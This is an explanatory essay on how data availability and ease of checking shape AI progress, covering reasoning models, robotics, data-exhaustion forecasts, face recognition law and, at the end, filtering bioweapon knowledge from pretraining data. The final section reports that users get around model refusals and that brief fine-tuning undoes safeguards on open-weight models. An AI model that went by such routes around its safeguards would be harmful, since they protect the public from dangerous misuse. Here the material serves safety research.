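These models can also prove theorems without writing in Lean. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) examined the results on 372 open problems that OpenAI released on 6 October, and found that only 42% came with a complete Lean proof. The model had evidently learned to write mathematics for human readers too. Lean can't check whether a formal statement means the same as the original question, so somebody still has to compare the two.

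### The verifier's law

Jason Wei, who worked on reasoning models at OpenAI, generalizes this pattern in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. He proposes that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. A task is highly verifiable if everyone agrees on what a good solution is, a solution can be checked in seconds, many solutions can be checked at once, the result of the check closely tracks quality, and solutions are easy to rank from better to worse. He predicts that AI will solve every task that is solvable and easy to verify.

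Wei's evidence is that AI has solved most proposed benchmarks, and that most of them are easy to verify. But as he acknowledges, a benchmark that is hard to verify would struggle to become popular. Popular benchmarks therefore include few cases that could prove him wrong. The comparison between DeepSeek's two models is better evidence, because the pretraining stays the same while the ease of checking varies.

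*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) argues that the human data capable of improving a strong model is running out in mathematics, programming and science, and that most progress will soon come from what AI systems learn by acting and seeing the results. One of its examples is AlphaProof, which started from about 100,000 human proofs and generated 100 million more. Silver helped build both AlphaProof and AlphaGo Zero, so he is not a neutral judge of the method, but the results in mathematics and Go support him.

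Silver and Sutton's case for AI that learns from experience is weaker outside mathematics and games. They suggest, for example, that a health assistant could learn from its users' heart rates and sleep. But resting heart rate is a slow and unreliable check on an exercise plan, because it may take weeks to respond and also changes with illness and stress. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that earlier systems of this kind mastered simulated tasks with clear rewards but did not progress to open-ended, real-world problems.

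### What practice owes to human text

AlphaGo Zero could start from random moves because every game of Go has a winner, however badly both sides play. A language model that wrote random tokens would almost never solve an equation. If a model makes 16 attempts at a question and they all fail, they all get the same reward, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them about how to solve it.

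Pretraining makes the early successes possible. If a model has a 15.6% chance of solving a question on each attempt, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.844¹⁶, or about 93%. With a 0.1% chance per attempt, it is only 1.6%. Guo and colleagues write that their model's 14.8 trillion tokens of pretraining data contained a great deal of mathematics and code, which enabled it to produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from. When they first tried reinforcement learning on smaller models, it brought no meaningful improvement on AIME problems.

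DeepSeek's pretraining text also included answers from OpenAI's models that people had posted on the web, so the model might have picked up its reasoning habits by imitation. To test this, Guo and colleagues applied the method to Qwen2-Math-7B, a small mathematics model that Alibaba released before OpenAI's first reasoning model came out. After this training, the model reached 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own fine-tuned version. Practice evidently works without examples from a reasoning model, although this small model still scored far below R1.

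The checks also depend on human work. DeepSeek collected 7,655 problems from two programming contest sites, which don't publish their tests. It had a model write new tests, then used contestants' correct programs to discard faulty tests and their incorrect programs to find tests that caught mistakes. People had also worked out the answers to the 26,000 mathematics questions.

GitHub Copilot's first model learned mainly by predicting public code, so plentiful data seems to explain why programming ability arrived early. Practice on problems with tests to check the answers explains more of the later progress. Formal mathematics had excellent ways to check proofs but little formal data, and it advanced quickly only after models had learned from a lot of ordinary mathematics and code.

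### Easy to check but hard to see

Questions about pictures fit the verifier's law poorly. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) contains 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. A program can check the answers instantly, yet questions about pictures account for most of the mistakes that models still make.

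Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models, and the best five answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Two AI judges attributed 73% and 72% of all wrong answers, respectively, to errors of visual perception. Many such errors are to be expected because 58% of the questions include an image, but models still got questions with an image wrong at least about twice as often as questions without one. The test overstates how often models fail at easy questions in general, because it includes only questions that some model had already got wrong.

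Kelly and colleagues found that extra reasoning was much less useful for images than for text. Their measure gave a model credit only if it answered four similar questions correctly on all four attempts at each. When they reduced the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low, its score fell from 97.5% to 55.1% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% on vision tasks. A likely reason is that a model can redo a calculation but can't recover a detail it never extracted from the image.

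A shortage of suitable data may be part of the problem. People who post a photograph of some mugs rarely note which ones are steaming, so a developer who wants a model to practise on such questions has to either pay someone to count or generate artificial images. The weakness also appears in *HumanSightBench* (2026), a separate collection of 2,876 visual questions that are easy for people. But it is shrinking. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 90.2% on the vision tasks by the strict measure, not far below its 98.3% on the mathematical ones.

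### Robots

Robots need to see well, and robotics also lacks most of what helped mathematics and programming. People have filmed an enormous amount of human activity, but a video of someone tying a shoelace doesn't record how hard each finger pulled, and a robot's hand is built differently from a person's. Robot data usually comes from people operating a robot by remote control, one movement at a time.

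Open X-Embodiment, a 2023 project by 21 institutions, combined existing datasets into a collection of more than a million movements from 22 kinds of robot. In laboratories with little data of their own, a model trained on this collection succeeded about 50% more often on average than the laboratories' own methods. Sharing data helped, as it had in speech recognition, but a million short movements is far less data than the text available to a language model.

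Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, estimated in 2025 that a person would need about 100,000 years to read the text used to train a large language model. The 15 trillion tokens used to train the language model Apertus come to about 11 trillion words, which would take roughly 90,000 years to read at 240 words a minute. The start-up Generalist had one of the largest robot collections that year, with 270,000 hours of recorded movement, or about 31 years. The reading time is about 3,000 times longer, although an hour of reading is hard to compare with an hour of folding towels. Robot developers can narrow the gap by starting from models that have already learned from text and images.

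Checking a robot's work also takes effort. After a robot folds a shirt, a person or machine has to judge the result and unfold the shirt for the next attempt. In November 2025 the start-up Physical Intelligence reported that its robots had improved at making espresso, folding laundry and assembling boxes by learning from their own attempts, but people still had to mark attempts as successes or failures and take control to correct mistakes.

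Speed is probably a smaller obstacle for robotics than the need to cover a wide variety of objects and rooms and to judge reliably whether each attempt succeeded. In about five weeks, a hundred robots each making one attempt a minute could make as many attempts as DeepSeek's model did, not counting the time needed to reset the task.

Robots can practice far more in simulation than in the real world, and a simulator can check each attempt automatically, but its physics is never quite right. In 2019 OpenAI trained a robot hand to solve a Rubik's Cube with the equivalent of about 13,000 years of simulated practice. The real hand solved the hardest scrambles only 20% of the time. Simulation works better for walking and running, which depend mostly on the robot's own body and the ground. A simulator can also easily detect whether the robot has fallen. In April 2026 a humanoid robot ran a half-marathon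 in Beijing in about 50 minutes, faster than the human world record.

Household robots lack both plentiful data and easy ways to check results, so their slow progress can't show which matters more. Legged robots and self-driving cars provide better evidence. Legged robots had little recorded movement to imitate but could practise in simulation, which supports the explanation based on checking. Self-driving cars support the data explanation better, because companies could record millions of miles of driving. Waymo has offered the public driverless rides since 2020. However, a car also has an easier job than a household robot, since it only has to steer, accelerate and brake without touching anything.

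Goldberg proposes using conventional engineering to make robots good enough to sell, then collecting data while they work. He co-founded a company that makes parcel-sorting robots, so he has a commercial interest in this approach. If he is right, robot data will accumulate where there is demand for robots, and factories and warehouses will have capable robots well before homes do.

Robots have already given impressive demonstrations in homelike settings. In January 2026 the robot maker Figure released a video of a humanoid unloading and reloading a dishwasher in about four minutes without human help. It is hard to tell from such a video how often the robot fails or whether it could manage in an unfamiliar kitchen. Other laboratories can't easily repeat the test because they would need the same robot and kitchen, whereas anyone with a computer can use Lean to check a proof.

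## Can data availability predict which capability comes next?

Household robots lag partly because people have recorded so few robot movements. If a shortage of data usually delays a capability, a forecaster could guess from today's datasets which capabilities will come soon. Researchers have also used data to predict when progress would slow, and the best-known such forecast is now four years old.

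### The forecast that text would run out

Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) compared the amount of text in the world with the growth of training sets in *Will we run out of data?*. They counted text as high-quality if it had passed some test of usefulness, such as peer review or readers' votes. They estimated that about 9 trillion words of it existed (range 4.6 to 17 trillion), and the largest training set already had 2 trillion. Training sets were growing by more than 50% a year and the supply of high-quality text by only 4% to 5%, so developers would probably use it all by 2026. Lower-quality text would last until at least 2030.

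Two years later, Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?* revised the group's earlier date, giving an 80% chance that developers will exhaust the supply of public human text between 2026 and 2032. It raised the estimated supply to 300 trillion tokens, with a range of 100 to 1,000 trillion, for two reasons. Carefully filtered web pages had turned out to train models better than books and papers did, which multiplied the estimate by five. Models could also reuse the same text several times with little loss, which multiplied it by another two to five.

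The date also depends on how much text companies use per model parameter. A small model is cheaper to run, so a company may train it on far more text than the scaling law recommends. The supply would last until 2027 at five times the recommended text per parameter, but would have run out in 2025 at a hundred times.

Training sets outgrew Villalobos and colleagues' 2022 estimate of the supply of high-quality text roughly on schedule. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15.6 trillion tokens in 2024, according to *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026). That is about 12.5 trillion words, more than the central estimate for all high-quality text in existence. Alibaba's Qwen3 used 36 trillion tokens a year later, which exceeded even the top of the estimated range, although some of that text was synthetic. No obvious shortage followed, because developers had learned to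 use text that the forecast had classed as low-quality.

It is too early to judge the 2024 forecast. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a training set of more than 32 trillion tokens, about a third of the lowest figure in Epoch AI's range. The leading American companies don't publish the size of theirs, so they may be closer to the limit. Elon Musk has claimed that AI has exhausted all human data, and the OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever has said that the world has reached "peak data". OpenMined's *No, AI hasn't run out of data* argues that this framing is wrong. OpenAI's pretraining loss has also fallen faster since early 2026, which is hard to reconcile with a severe shortage.

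Some fields and languages may run short of data much sooner than others. Stan (2026) reports in *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* that Chinese accounts for only 1.3% of web content, and that the Chinese government plans to build national AI datasets by 2028.

### Will data become the bottleneck?

Web text grows by about 3% a year, while the computing power developers use for pretraining grows fourfold, according to *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025). Developers will therefore have more and more computing power for each new page of text.

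Developers can train on some text more than once. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) cites the finding behind Epoch AI's revision, that up to four passes through the same text are nearly as good as new text. But *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) estimates that this holds only for models of around 3 billion parameters, and that larger models should be trained with less repetition. If developers could not reuse any text for the largest models, Epoch AI's estimate of 300 trillion tokens would fall to between 60 and 150 trillion.

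Better training methods might compensate for a shortage of data. *Pre-training under infinite compute* describes a recipe that combines much larger models with ensembles, in which several models make each prediction together. The standard recipe would need 5.17 times as much text to match it, even with unlimited computing power. However, the experiment used only 200 million tokens, about 1/78,000 of Llama 3's training set.

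Other kinds of data are far more plentiful than text. Rough estimates put video at 1,000 to 10,000 trillion tokens, and the output of internet-connected sensors at 100,000 trillion a year. Most of this data is much less informative, since a model usually learns less from a frame of video than from a paragraph. Models can also write their own training data where software can check it. In other subjects, errors may build up as each model learns from the last one's output. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) suggests that conversations with millions of users could supply examples just beyond what a model can already do.

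Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether a lack of data could stop AI from speeding up its own development. In their model, the importance of data is an elasticity:

elasticity = percentage change in capability / percentage change in data

Data becomes a bottleneck if other inputs, such as computing power, can't easily replace it, so that adding more of them achieves little. As a reason to expect such a bottleneck, Cunningham and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's argument that most algorithmic progress is really data progress. Against this, they cite a 2024 estimate that most algorithmic progress has helped models learn more from the same data. They think the gains from filtering web text may come only once, but that companies can keep buying data for the later stages of training, and AI may help produce it.

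Nobody outside the companies can calculate this elasticity, because there are almost no figures on what they spend on data. As a rough test, Epoch AI would expect laboratories to spend far more on data than on computing power if data became the bottleneck. In 2024 the leading laboratories did the reverse. In 2025 Beren Millidge put the revenue of Scale AI and Surge AI, two suppliers of labelled data, at around $1 billion each, but noted that laboratories still spent significantly less on data than on computing. By this test, data was not yet the main constraint.

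### A test on eight capabilities

A forecast of when text will run out doesn't predict which capability will arrive next. One way to test whether data can predict this is to score eight capabilities on the conditions that existed in 2012. In the table, 2 means good conditions, 1 means mixed and 0 means poor. The checking score reflects how easily a machine could test a new answer. It is 1 if the machine had to compare the new answer with a human answer or a laboratory result.

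| Capability | Near or above a human standard | Recorded | Access | Permission | Curation | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object recognition | 2014 (ImageNet photographs) | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Speech recognition | 2015 (clearly read audiobooks) | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Go | 2016 (beat Lee Sedol) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Translation | 2018 (Chinese news into English) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
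| Protein structure | 2020 (near-experimental accuracy) | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Music | 2025 (listeners can't tell) | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Mathematics | 2025 (olympiad gold) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Household robotics | Not yet | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The scores are judgements, and another scorer could reasonably change many of them by a point. Robotics gets 2 for permission because a robot maker owns the recordings it makes. Some of the dates are also debatable. Microsoft claimed in 2018 to have matched professional translators, but other researchers disputed the claim.

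Eight capabilities make 28 pairs, or 27 without music and mathematics, which share a date. If one capability in a pair scores higher on a factor, the factor predicts that this capability will arrive first. Curation, for instance, correctly puts translation before music but wrongly puts protein structure before Go.

| Factor | Right | Wrong | No prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded data | 15 | 1 | 11 |
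| Access | 16 | 3 | 8 |
| Permission | 9 | 7 | 11 |
| Curation | 17 | 2 | 8 |
| Checking | 13 | 6 | 8 |

Recorded data, access and curation predict the order of capabilities well, while permission does little better than chance. But much of this success comes from robotics, which is last on the list and scores 0 on every factor except permission. Without robotics, checking orders 7 pairs correctly and 6 incorrectly.

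The four data scores separate early capabilities from late ones better than they predict the order of arrival. They total 7 or 8 for each of the five capabilities that had arrived by 2020, and 4 or less for each of the other three. Translation has the highest total of the first five but arrived fourth. The scores also don't predict when a capability will arrive.

Small changes alter the ranking of the factors. If the arrival of speech recognition is dated to 2022, when it could handle everyday recordings, access predicts 19 pairs correctly and none incorrectly, which ranks it above curation.

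Hindsight also makes the results look better than a real forecast would. Protein structure scores 1 for recorded data because biologists had tens of thousands of structures in 2012, far fewer than the millions of labelled photographs. Researchers now know that 10,000 protein chains are nearly enough, and using that knowledge to raise the score to 2 would remove the factor's only mistake. The choice of capabilities is also biased, since seven of the eight have arrived, and a forecaster in 2012 would have had to consider many that haven't. The factors became popular partly because they explain these successes. The table also omits computing power, which mattered a great deal for Go.

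Proof checkers already worked well in 2012, so a forecast based on automatic checking would have had AI becoming good at mathematics at about the same time as Go. Mathematics took nine years longer because training by practice had to start from a model pretrained on human text. Now that such models exist, automatic checking is probably a much better guide to which capability comes next than it was in 2012.

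### Abilities that leave few records

Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026) argue in *Cognitive Dark Matter* that AI progresses where training data and tests are plentiful and stalls where they are scarce. They use "dark matter" to mean mental processes that shape what people do but are hard to infer from what they write or say, such as noticing one's own mistakes, changing a failing strategy, learning throughout life and understanding other people's feelings. They expect AI to remain unreliable at these until researchers collect data on the processes themselves, by tracking people's eyes, recording their brain activity or asking them to think aloud.

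Researchers found that large brain-imaging datasets mostly cover vision and language, which AI already handles well, and rarely cover the abilities it lacks. This is weak evidence that brain data would help AI, because AI learned vision and language from photographs and text, not brain scans. AI and brain-imaging research may also both have started with the abilities that are easiest to study.

They also divide the length of task a model completes 80% of the time by the length it completes 50% of the time, measuring length by how long people take. If the model were equally likely to fail in every minute of work, the ratio would be ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or 0.32. The ratio has stayed at about 0.2 from GPT-4 to Anthropic's Mythos, and for people it is 0.04. Failures therefore become less likely as a task goes on, but much more so for people, perhaps because people notice and repair their mistakes.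 Yet over the same period, the length of task that models completed half the time rose 240-fold, from 4 minutes to 16 hours. An ability can therefore stay weak for lack of data while models improve rapidly at work that seems to require it.

Cunningham and colleagues also expect uneven progress. They think AI may soon speed up its own development in tasks that are easy to check, such as programming and mathematics, while improving slowly at messier work.

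*Importance of Data in AI-Enabled Biological Models* (2026) quotes a US National Academies report that calls biological data "the leading indicators" of new AI applications in the life sciences. Databases contain millions of virus sequences, but few come with measurements of how infectious the virus is, and according to the report, models can't reliably predict how easily a virus spreads. A large new dataset linking sequences to such measurements would suggest that this may change. It might not change quickly, since the Protein Data Bank was almost 50 years old when AlphaFold 2 succeeded.

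### Signals to watch

Several kinds of data collection have come before a capability:

| Signal | Earlier example | What followed | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new labelled archive | ImageNet, 2009 | Near-human object recognition, 2014 | 5 years |
| A new practice environment | Arcade Learning Environment, 2013 | Human-level play at 29 Atari games, 2015 | 2 years |
| Sensors in everyday use | Google's self-driving cars, from 2009 | Driverless rides for the public, 2020 | 11 years |
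| Purchases of expert work | Labelled cancer records | Automatic screening of patients for trials | Not published |

The last example comes from *大模型竞争进入下半场*, by the Chinese journalist 姚 (2026). Specialists at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer centre in New York, worked with the data company Snorkel AI to find patients with HER2-positive cancer. They wrote eight rules for classifying medical records and refined them against 3,200 records that experts had labelled by hand. The resulting model was 93% accurate, and the centre now uses it to screen patients for clinical trials. This capability is narrow, but Millidge argues that laboratories have improved general models in the same way, by paying doctors and PhDs to write questions and worked answers. He acknowledges that he has no detailed evidence.

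A company's purchases help forecasters even if they don't cause the capability, because they show what the company is trying to build. Millidge reports that laboratories commission practice versions of websites such as Amazon and Airbnb, an early sign of AI agents that can shop and book travel.

Investors are now funding the collection of data for household robots. 姚 reports that Mecka AI, a two-year-old company that pays people to wear motion sensors while they make coffee or repair appliances, has raised $60 million at a $500 million valuation. The example of cars in the table suggests that such recordings can lead to a capability, but nobody has yet shown that recordings of people's movements will produce a reliable household robot.

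Other purchases are harder to interpret. 钛媒体's *AI公司，批量抢购旧书* reports that AI companies are ordering up to a million used books at a time, and that booksellers' sales have risen fivefold within months. The orders might point to a coming improvement in specialist knowledge or long-form writing, or they might equally reflect the *Bartz* ruling, which favoured buying books over pirating them.

Many new datasets attract little work, as Ott and colleagues found with benchmarks, so false alarms are also common. Forecasters may also have less time to react than in the older examples. Mineault and colleagues note that AI took nearly 20 years to reach human level on the early benchmarks for speech and handwriting, but only about two years on recent ones for language and reasoning.

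## Did privacy law and withdrawn datasets slow face recognition?

Restricting data might delay a capability, and face recognition is one of the few that people have tried to hold back this way. Since 2008, legislators, courts, privacy regulators and some dataset creators have restricted the use of photographs of faces.

A face recogniser is usually a neural network that turns a photograph of a face into a list of numbers, called a template. Training adjusts the network until photographs of the same person produce similar templates and photographs of different people don't. Developers therefore need many labelled photographs of each person, with varied lighting, ages and angles.

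### From news photographs to Facebook's albums

In 2007 researchers at the University of Massachusetts released Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a collection of 13,233 news photographs of 5,749 people. Most earlier collections showed people posing in laboratories. In the LFW test, a program classifies pairs of photographs as showing the same person or two different people, so guessing would score 50%. The best system in 2010 scored 84.5%.

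LFW was large enough for testing but too small to train a good neural network. Facebook had far more photographs, and its users had spent years tagging their friends in them. In *DeepFace*, Taigman, Yang and colleagues (2014) trained a network on four million images of more than 4,000 people. It scored 97.35% on LFW, just below human accuracy of about 97.5%. A year later Google reached 99.63% after training on at least 100 million images from its own collection.

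University researchers could not use either company's photographs. Microsoft gave them a substitute with *MS-Celeb-1M* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2016), which released 10 million web images of about 100,000 people. It was then the largest public training set for faces. Microsoft called the people celebrities, but many were fairly ordinary citizens, and nobody had asked for their consent.

A program could score well on LFW and still fail to pick a stranger out of a crowd. A program that wrongly matches one in every 1,000 pairs of strangers would produce about 1,000 false matches in a search through a million faces. *MegaFace* (2015) introduced a harder test, in which programs had to find the right person among up to a million other faces taken from Flickr. Some systems that scored above 95% on LFW succeeded in only 35% to 75% of searches with a million other faces.

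### Datasets that outlived their withdrawal

In April 2019 Microsoft took down its face dataset MS-Celeb-1M, and researchers at Duke University took down DukeMTMC, a collection of campus surveillance video that developers used to train programs to follow a person from one camera to the next. Critics had pointed out that companies tied to mass surveillance were using both datasets. Microsoft said only that "the research challenge is over", while one of DukeMTMC's creators apologised for breaking the university's research ethics rules. The University of Washington stopped distributing MegaFace in 2020.

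In *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (2021), Peng, Mathur and Narayanan investigated whether researchers stopped using the first two datasets. They gathered papers that cited either dataset or its derivatives, meaning edited copies, relabelled versions and models trained on the data. They read about a fifth of them to see which had actually used the data.

| | MS-Celeb-1M | DukeMTMC |
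|---|---|---|
| Papers citing the dataset or a derivative | 1,404 | 1,393 |
| Papers read | 276 | 275 |
| Uses in papers published in 2020 | 54 | 73 |
| – of the original dataset | 11 | 1 |
| – of a derivative dataset | 17 | 72 |
| – of a trained model | 26 | 0 |

Since the sample was about a fifth of the total, the full number of uses in 2020 was probably around 270 for MS-Celeb-1M and 365 for DukeMTMC. Some of these papers may have been under way before the withdrawals, but the data was also still easy to get. Anyone could download MS-Celeb-1M from a file-sharing site, and two popular edited versions of DukeMTMC remained online.

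Trained models were the hardest to recall. A company could use one without handling the photographs it was trained on. Microsoft's licence for MS-Celeb-1M allowed only non-commercial research and prohibited people from passing on derivatives. Peng and colleagues found 21 GitHub repositories containing models trained on the dataset. Only three repeated the non-commercial condition, while nine had licences that allowed commercial use and nine had no licence.

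Use of MS-Celeb-1M may have fallen later. *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning*, a 2023 follow-up of sorts, found only four GitHub projects still using it in December 2022. The two counts relied on different searches, so the fall may be smaller than it looks. Researchers also had less need for the old dataset by then, because a group led from Tsinghua University had released WebFace260M in 2021, with 260 million web images of four million people. The withdrawals evidently didn't stop others from building larger collections in the same way.

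### Illinois and Facebook

Illinois passed its Biometric Information Privacy Act in 2008, before face recognition worked well. The law requires companies to get people's written consent before collecting scans of their faces, fingerprints or eyes, and it lets people sue for $1,000 per negligent violation or $5,000 per deliberate one. Sidley's *Seventh Circuit Limits Potential Damages Under BIPA, Holds 2024 Amendment Applies Retroactively* (2026) explains that a person can now recover damages only once, not once per scan, and that in April 2026 a federal appeals court applied this limit to pending cases.

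Some companies kept products out of Illinois because of its biometric privacy law. Sony, for example, did not sell its robot dog Aibo there because the dog recognises its owners' faces. Facebook continued to offer Illinois users a feature that suggested whom to tag in a photograph. Users there sued the company in 2015, and a judge approved a $650 million settlement in early 2021.

That November Facebook closed the feature worldwide and said it would delete the templates of more than a billion people. Without the templates, Facebook could no longer recognise those users, but it kept the DeepFace software, which had already learned from their photographs how to tell faces apart. In 2024 Facebook's parent company, Meta, began using face recognition again, to detect fraudulent advertisements that showed celebrities.

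### Clearview AI

A company that wants to identify strangers needs a second kind of data, a gallery of known faces to search. Clearview AI, an American company, built one by copying photographs from public websites, including social media. As Judge Hamilton (2026) describes it in *In re Clearview AI, Inc. Consumer Privacy Litigation*, a customer submits a photograph of an unknown person, and the program returns other photographs of that person with links to the pages they came from. Those pages may reveal the person's name, friends, religion or politics.

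American lawsuits have restricted Clearview's customers more than its data. In May 2022 the company settled a case brought by the American Civil Liberties Union and accepted a permanent ban on giving private parties access unless it complied with the Illinois act. According to Hamilton, its only customers since then have been federal and state agencies and their contractors. Kimery (2026) reports in *Clearview AI operational at BIA months before new facial recognition procurement* that one of these agencies, the Bureau of Indian Affairs, was using Clearview for missing-person investigations in 2026.

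A separate group of lawsuits sought compensation for everyone in the database. Clearview couldn't afford a large payment, so it offered the equivalent of a 23% stake in the company. On 13 July 2026 Hamilton's court cancelled the settlement because nobody had represented the people outside four favoured states, who were to receive the least. The settlement also set no new limits on Clearview's business, but the judges did not object to that.

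Italy, Greece and France each fined Clearview €20 million in 2022, and the Netherlands fined it €30.5 million in 2024. Regulators in all four countries also ordered it to stop processing their residents' data, but Clearview has no offices in the EU and has largely ignored them. Its database held about 3 billion images in early 2020, and *60 miliard tváří* (Vlačihová) now puts it at 60 billion faces.

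Britain's Information Commissioner fined Clearview more than £7.5 million in May 2022. A tribunal ruled in 2023 that the Commissioner had no jurisdiction, but a higher tribunal partly reversed that ruling in October 2025. The Court of Appeal heard Clearview's challenge from 19 to 21 October 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*). The judges must decide whether British privacy law covers a foreign company whose customers are foreign governments. *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (Burt, 2026) reports Clearview's argument that an order to delete data could end its business, presumably because it can't easily tell which of its photographs show people in Britain.

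### Accuracy kept improving

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tested face recognition programs for many years on photographs that developers never see. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2018) used 26.6 million portraits of 12.3 million people. The table shows the best results alongside the restrictions from the same years. A miss means the program failed to find a person who was in the gallery.

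| Test | Misses by the best programs | Restrictions since the previous test |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 5% | Illinois act (2008) |
| 2014 | 4% | Facebook stops suggesting tags in Europe (2012) |
| 2018 | 0.2% | EU data protection law takes effect (2018) |
| 2019 | Close to 0.1% | MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC withdrawn |
| 2024 | 0.15%, on a stricter measure | MegaFace withdrawn, Facebook settlement, actions against Clearview |

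The 2024 figure, reported in ID Tech Wire's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024), is for the Japanese company NEC. NEC's program also had to limit false alarms to one in 1,000 searches for people who weren't in the gallery, so the figure doesn't represent a decline in accuracy from 2019. Progress has continued since. IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a French-owned company, reports that its latest entry made over 40% fewer errors than its 2025 entry when matching visa and border photographs.

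The withdrawals came too late to prevent the large improvement between 2014 and 2018. They might have slowed later progress, but little improvement remained to be made. NIST attributed most of the remaining errors in 2019 to ageing, facial injuries and poor photographs, problems that a few million more celebrity pictures would probably not have fixed. Companies had also taken over much of the field, supplying only 3 of the 38 results added to LFW's website before 2014 but 41 of the 49 added after 2016. A company with its own photographs could continue its work when a public dataset was withdrawn.

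An order to delete its models didn't set one company back for long. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made the photo-storage company Everalbum, which had by then renamed itself Paravision, delete face recognition models trained on customers' photographs without proper consent. Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test* lists Paravision among the developers of the 12 leading programs in one category in February 2023.

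The restrictions delayed or removed particular products, such as Facebook's tagging feature and private access to Clearview, and made some products unavailable in Illinois or Europe. They had no visible effect on how accurately the best programs recognised faces.

### Chinese police as suppliers of data

While American and European authorities were restricting face data, Chinese police forces were giving companies access to it. A 2018 contract in Heilongjiang province required a system that could store and analyse at least 30 million face images. In *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022) measured how such access affected the companies.

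Beraja and colleagues identified 7,837 Chinese face recognition firms and matched them to government contracts from 2013 to 2019. A contract brings money, prestige and political connections as well as data. To isolate the effect of data, they compared firms whose first police contract came from an area with many surveillance cameras per person with firms whose first came from an area with few. The first group probably got far more video of faces. The researchers counted each firm's registered software products before and after its contract.

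Three years after the contract, firms in areas with few cameras had released about 5.8 more commercial products than would otherwise be expected, and firms in areas with many cameras about 7.7 more. The difference of 1.9 products, with a margin of error of about 1.1, equals 20.2% of what firms had produced before their contracts. The firms in areas with many cameras also released 2.9 more products for government use, an increase of 51.9%. Yang suggests in Harvard Magazine's *Authoritarian Regimes' AI Innovation Advantage* (2022) that firms didn't have to choose between the two markets because the same algorithm worked in both.

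The result does not seem to arise from better firms winning the data-rich contracts. The two groups' output had followed similar trends beforehand, and the result held after Beraja and colleagues adjusted for firms' age, funding and earlier output. It also held when they left out Beijing and Shanghai, where political connections matter most. The evidence on access to data is weaker, because they inferred it from the number of cameras and did not observe what the police handed over.

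The study is good evidence that a state can stimulate an industry by supplying data, even if it only meant to buy surveillance software. It is weaker evidence about when the capability arrived, because it counts products and doesn't measure accuracy. Facebook and Google had roughly matched human accuracy on LFW by 2015 without Chinese police video. The Chinese firms CloudWalk and SenseTime led several NIST categories in 2023, but the Japanese firm NEC led another. Police data seems to have helped Chinese firms turn face recognition into products, but it doesn't seem to have been necessary for the best accuracy.

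### Synthetic faces

Developers can now train face recognition networks on images of people who do not exist. In 2022 Microsoft, which had withdrawn MS-Celeb-1M three years earlier, released DigiFace-1M, a dataset of over a million computer-generated face images. A network trained only on these images scored 96.17% on the LFW benchmark, still below DeepFace's 2014 result. Adding a small number of real photographs to the training data brought its accuracy much closer to that of networks trained on real faces.

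Image generators have since produced more realistic faces and narrowed the gap further. But these generators were usually trained on real photographs, often collected from the web without consent, so recognition systems trained on their output still depend indirectly on real faces. LFW scores are also a poor guide to performance in searches through millions of people, where small differences in accuracy matter much more.

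Synthetic faces could make a ban on training with real photographs less of a burden for honest developers and easier for others to evade. But a program trained on invented faces still needs a gallery of real photographs to search, because it can identify a stranger only if the gallery includes that person. Rules on galleries may therefore limit the use of face recognition even after rules on training data have stopped making much difference.

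## Can removing data keep a dangerous capability out of a model?

Restrictions on photographs did little to stop face recognition from improving, partly because companies could find faces elsewhere. A developer that wants to limit its own model has more control because it chooses the training data. It can remove selected material before training, a method called data filtering.

Developers more often train a model to refuse dangerous requests than remove dangerous material from its training data. The knowledge stays in the model's parameters, and users sometimes find ways around the refusals. This is a particular problem for open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. A company can watch for misuse of a model it runs on its own computers, but it can't recall copies that other people already have. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that a few hundred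 steps of further training usually undo safeguards added to a finished model. The paper examines whether a model that was never trained on the dangerous material would resist such changes for longer.

### Removing a whole subject

O'Brien and colleagues tried to keep out knowledge related to biological weapons. They measured it with WMDP-Bio, a public test whose questions are harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge. Their filter has two stages:

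1. A program checks every document against a list of keywords, which a language model had extracted from about 24,000 documents on the subject. Any document with fewer than two of these words stays in the training set.
2. A small classifier reads the remaining documents and estimates how likely each is to contain unwanted material. The filter removes those that score above a threshold.

The first stage takes very little computation and clears more than 91% of documents. Running the classifier on the rest took about 0.83% of the computing power needed to train the model.

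The team then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. For the strictest version, they skipped the classifier and removed every document the keyword list flagged. This removed 8.42% of documents from the main part of pretraining and 9.36% from a shorter final stage that used more specialised text. When they used the classifier in the final stage, it removed only 4.96%.

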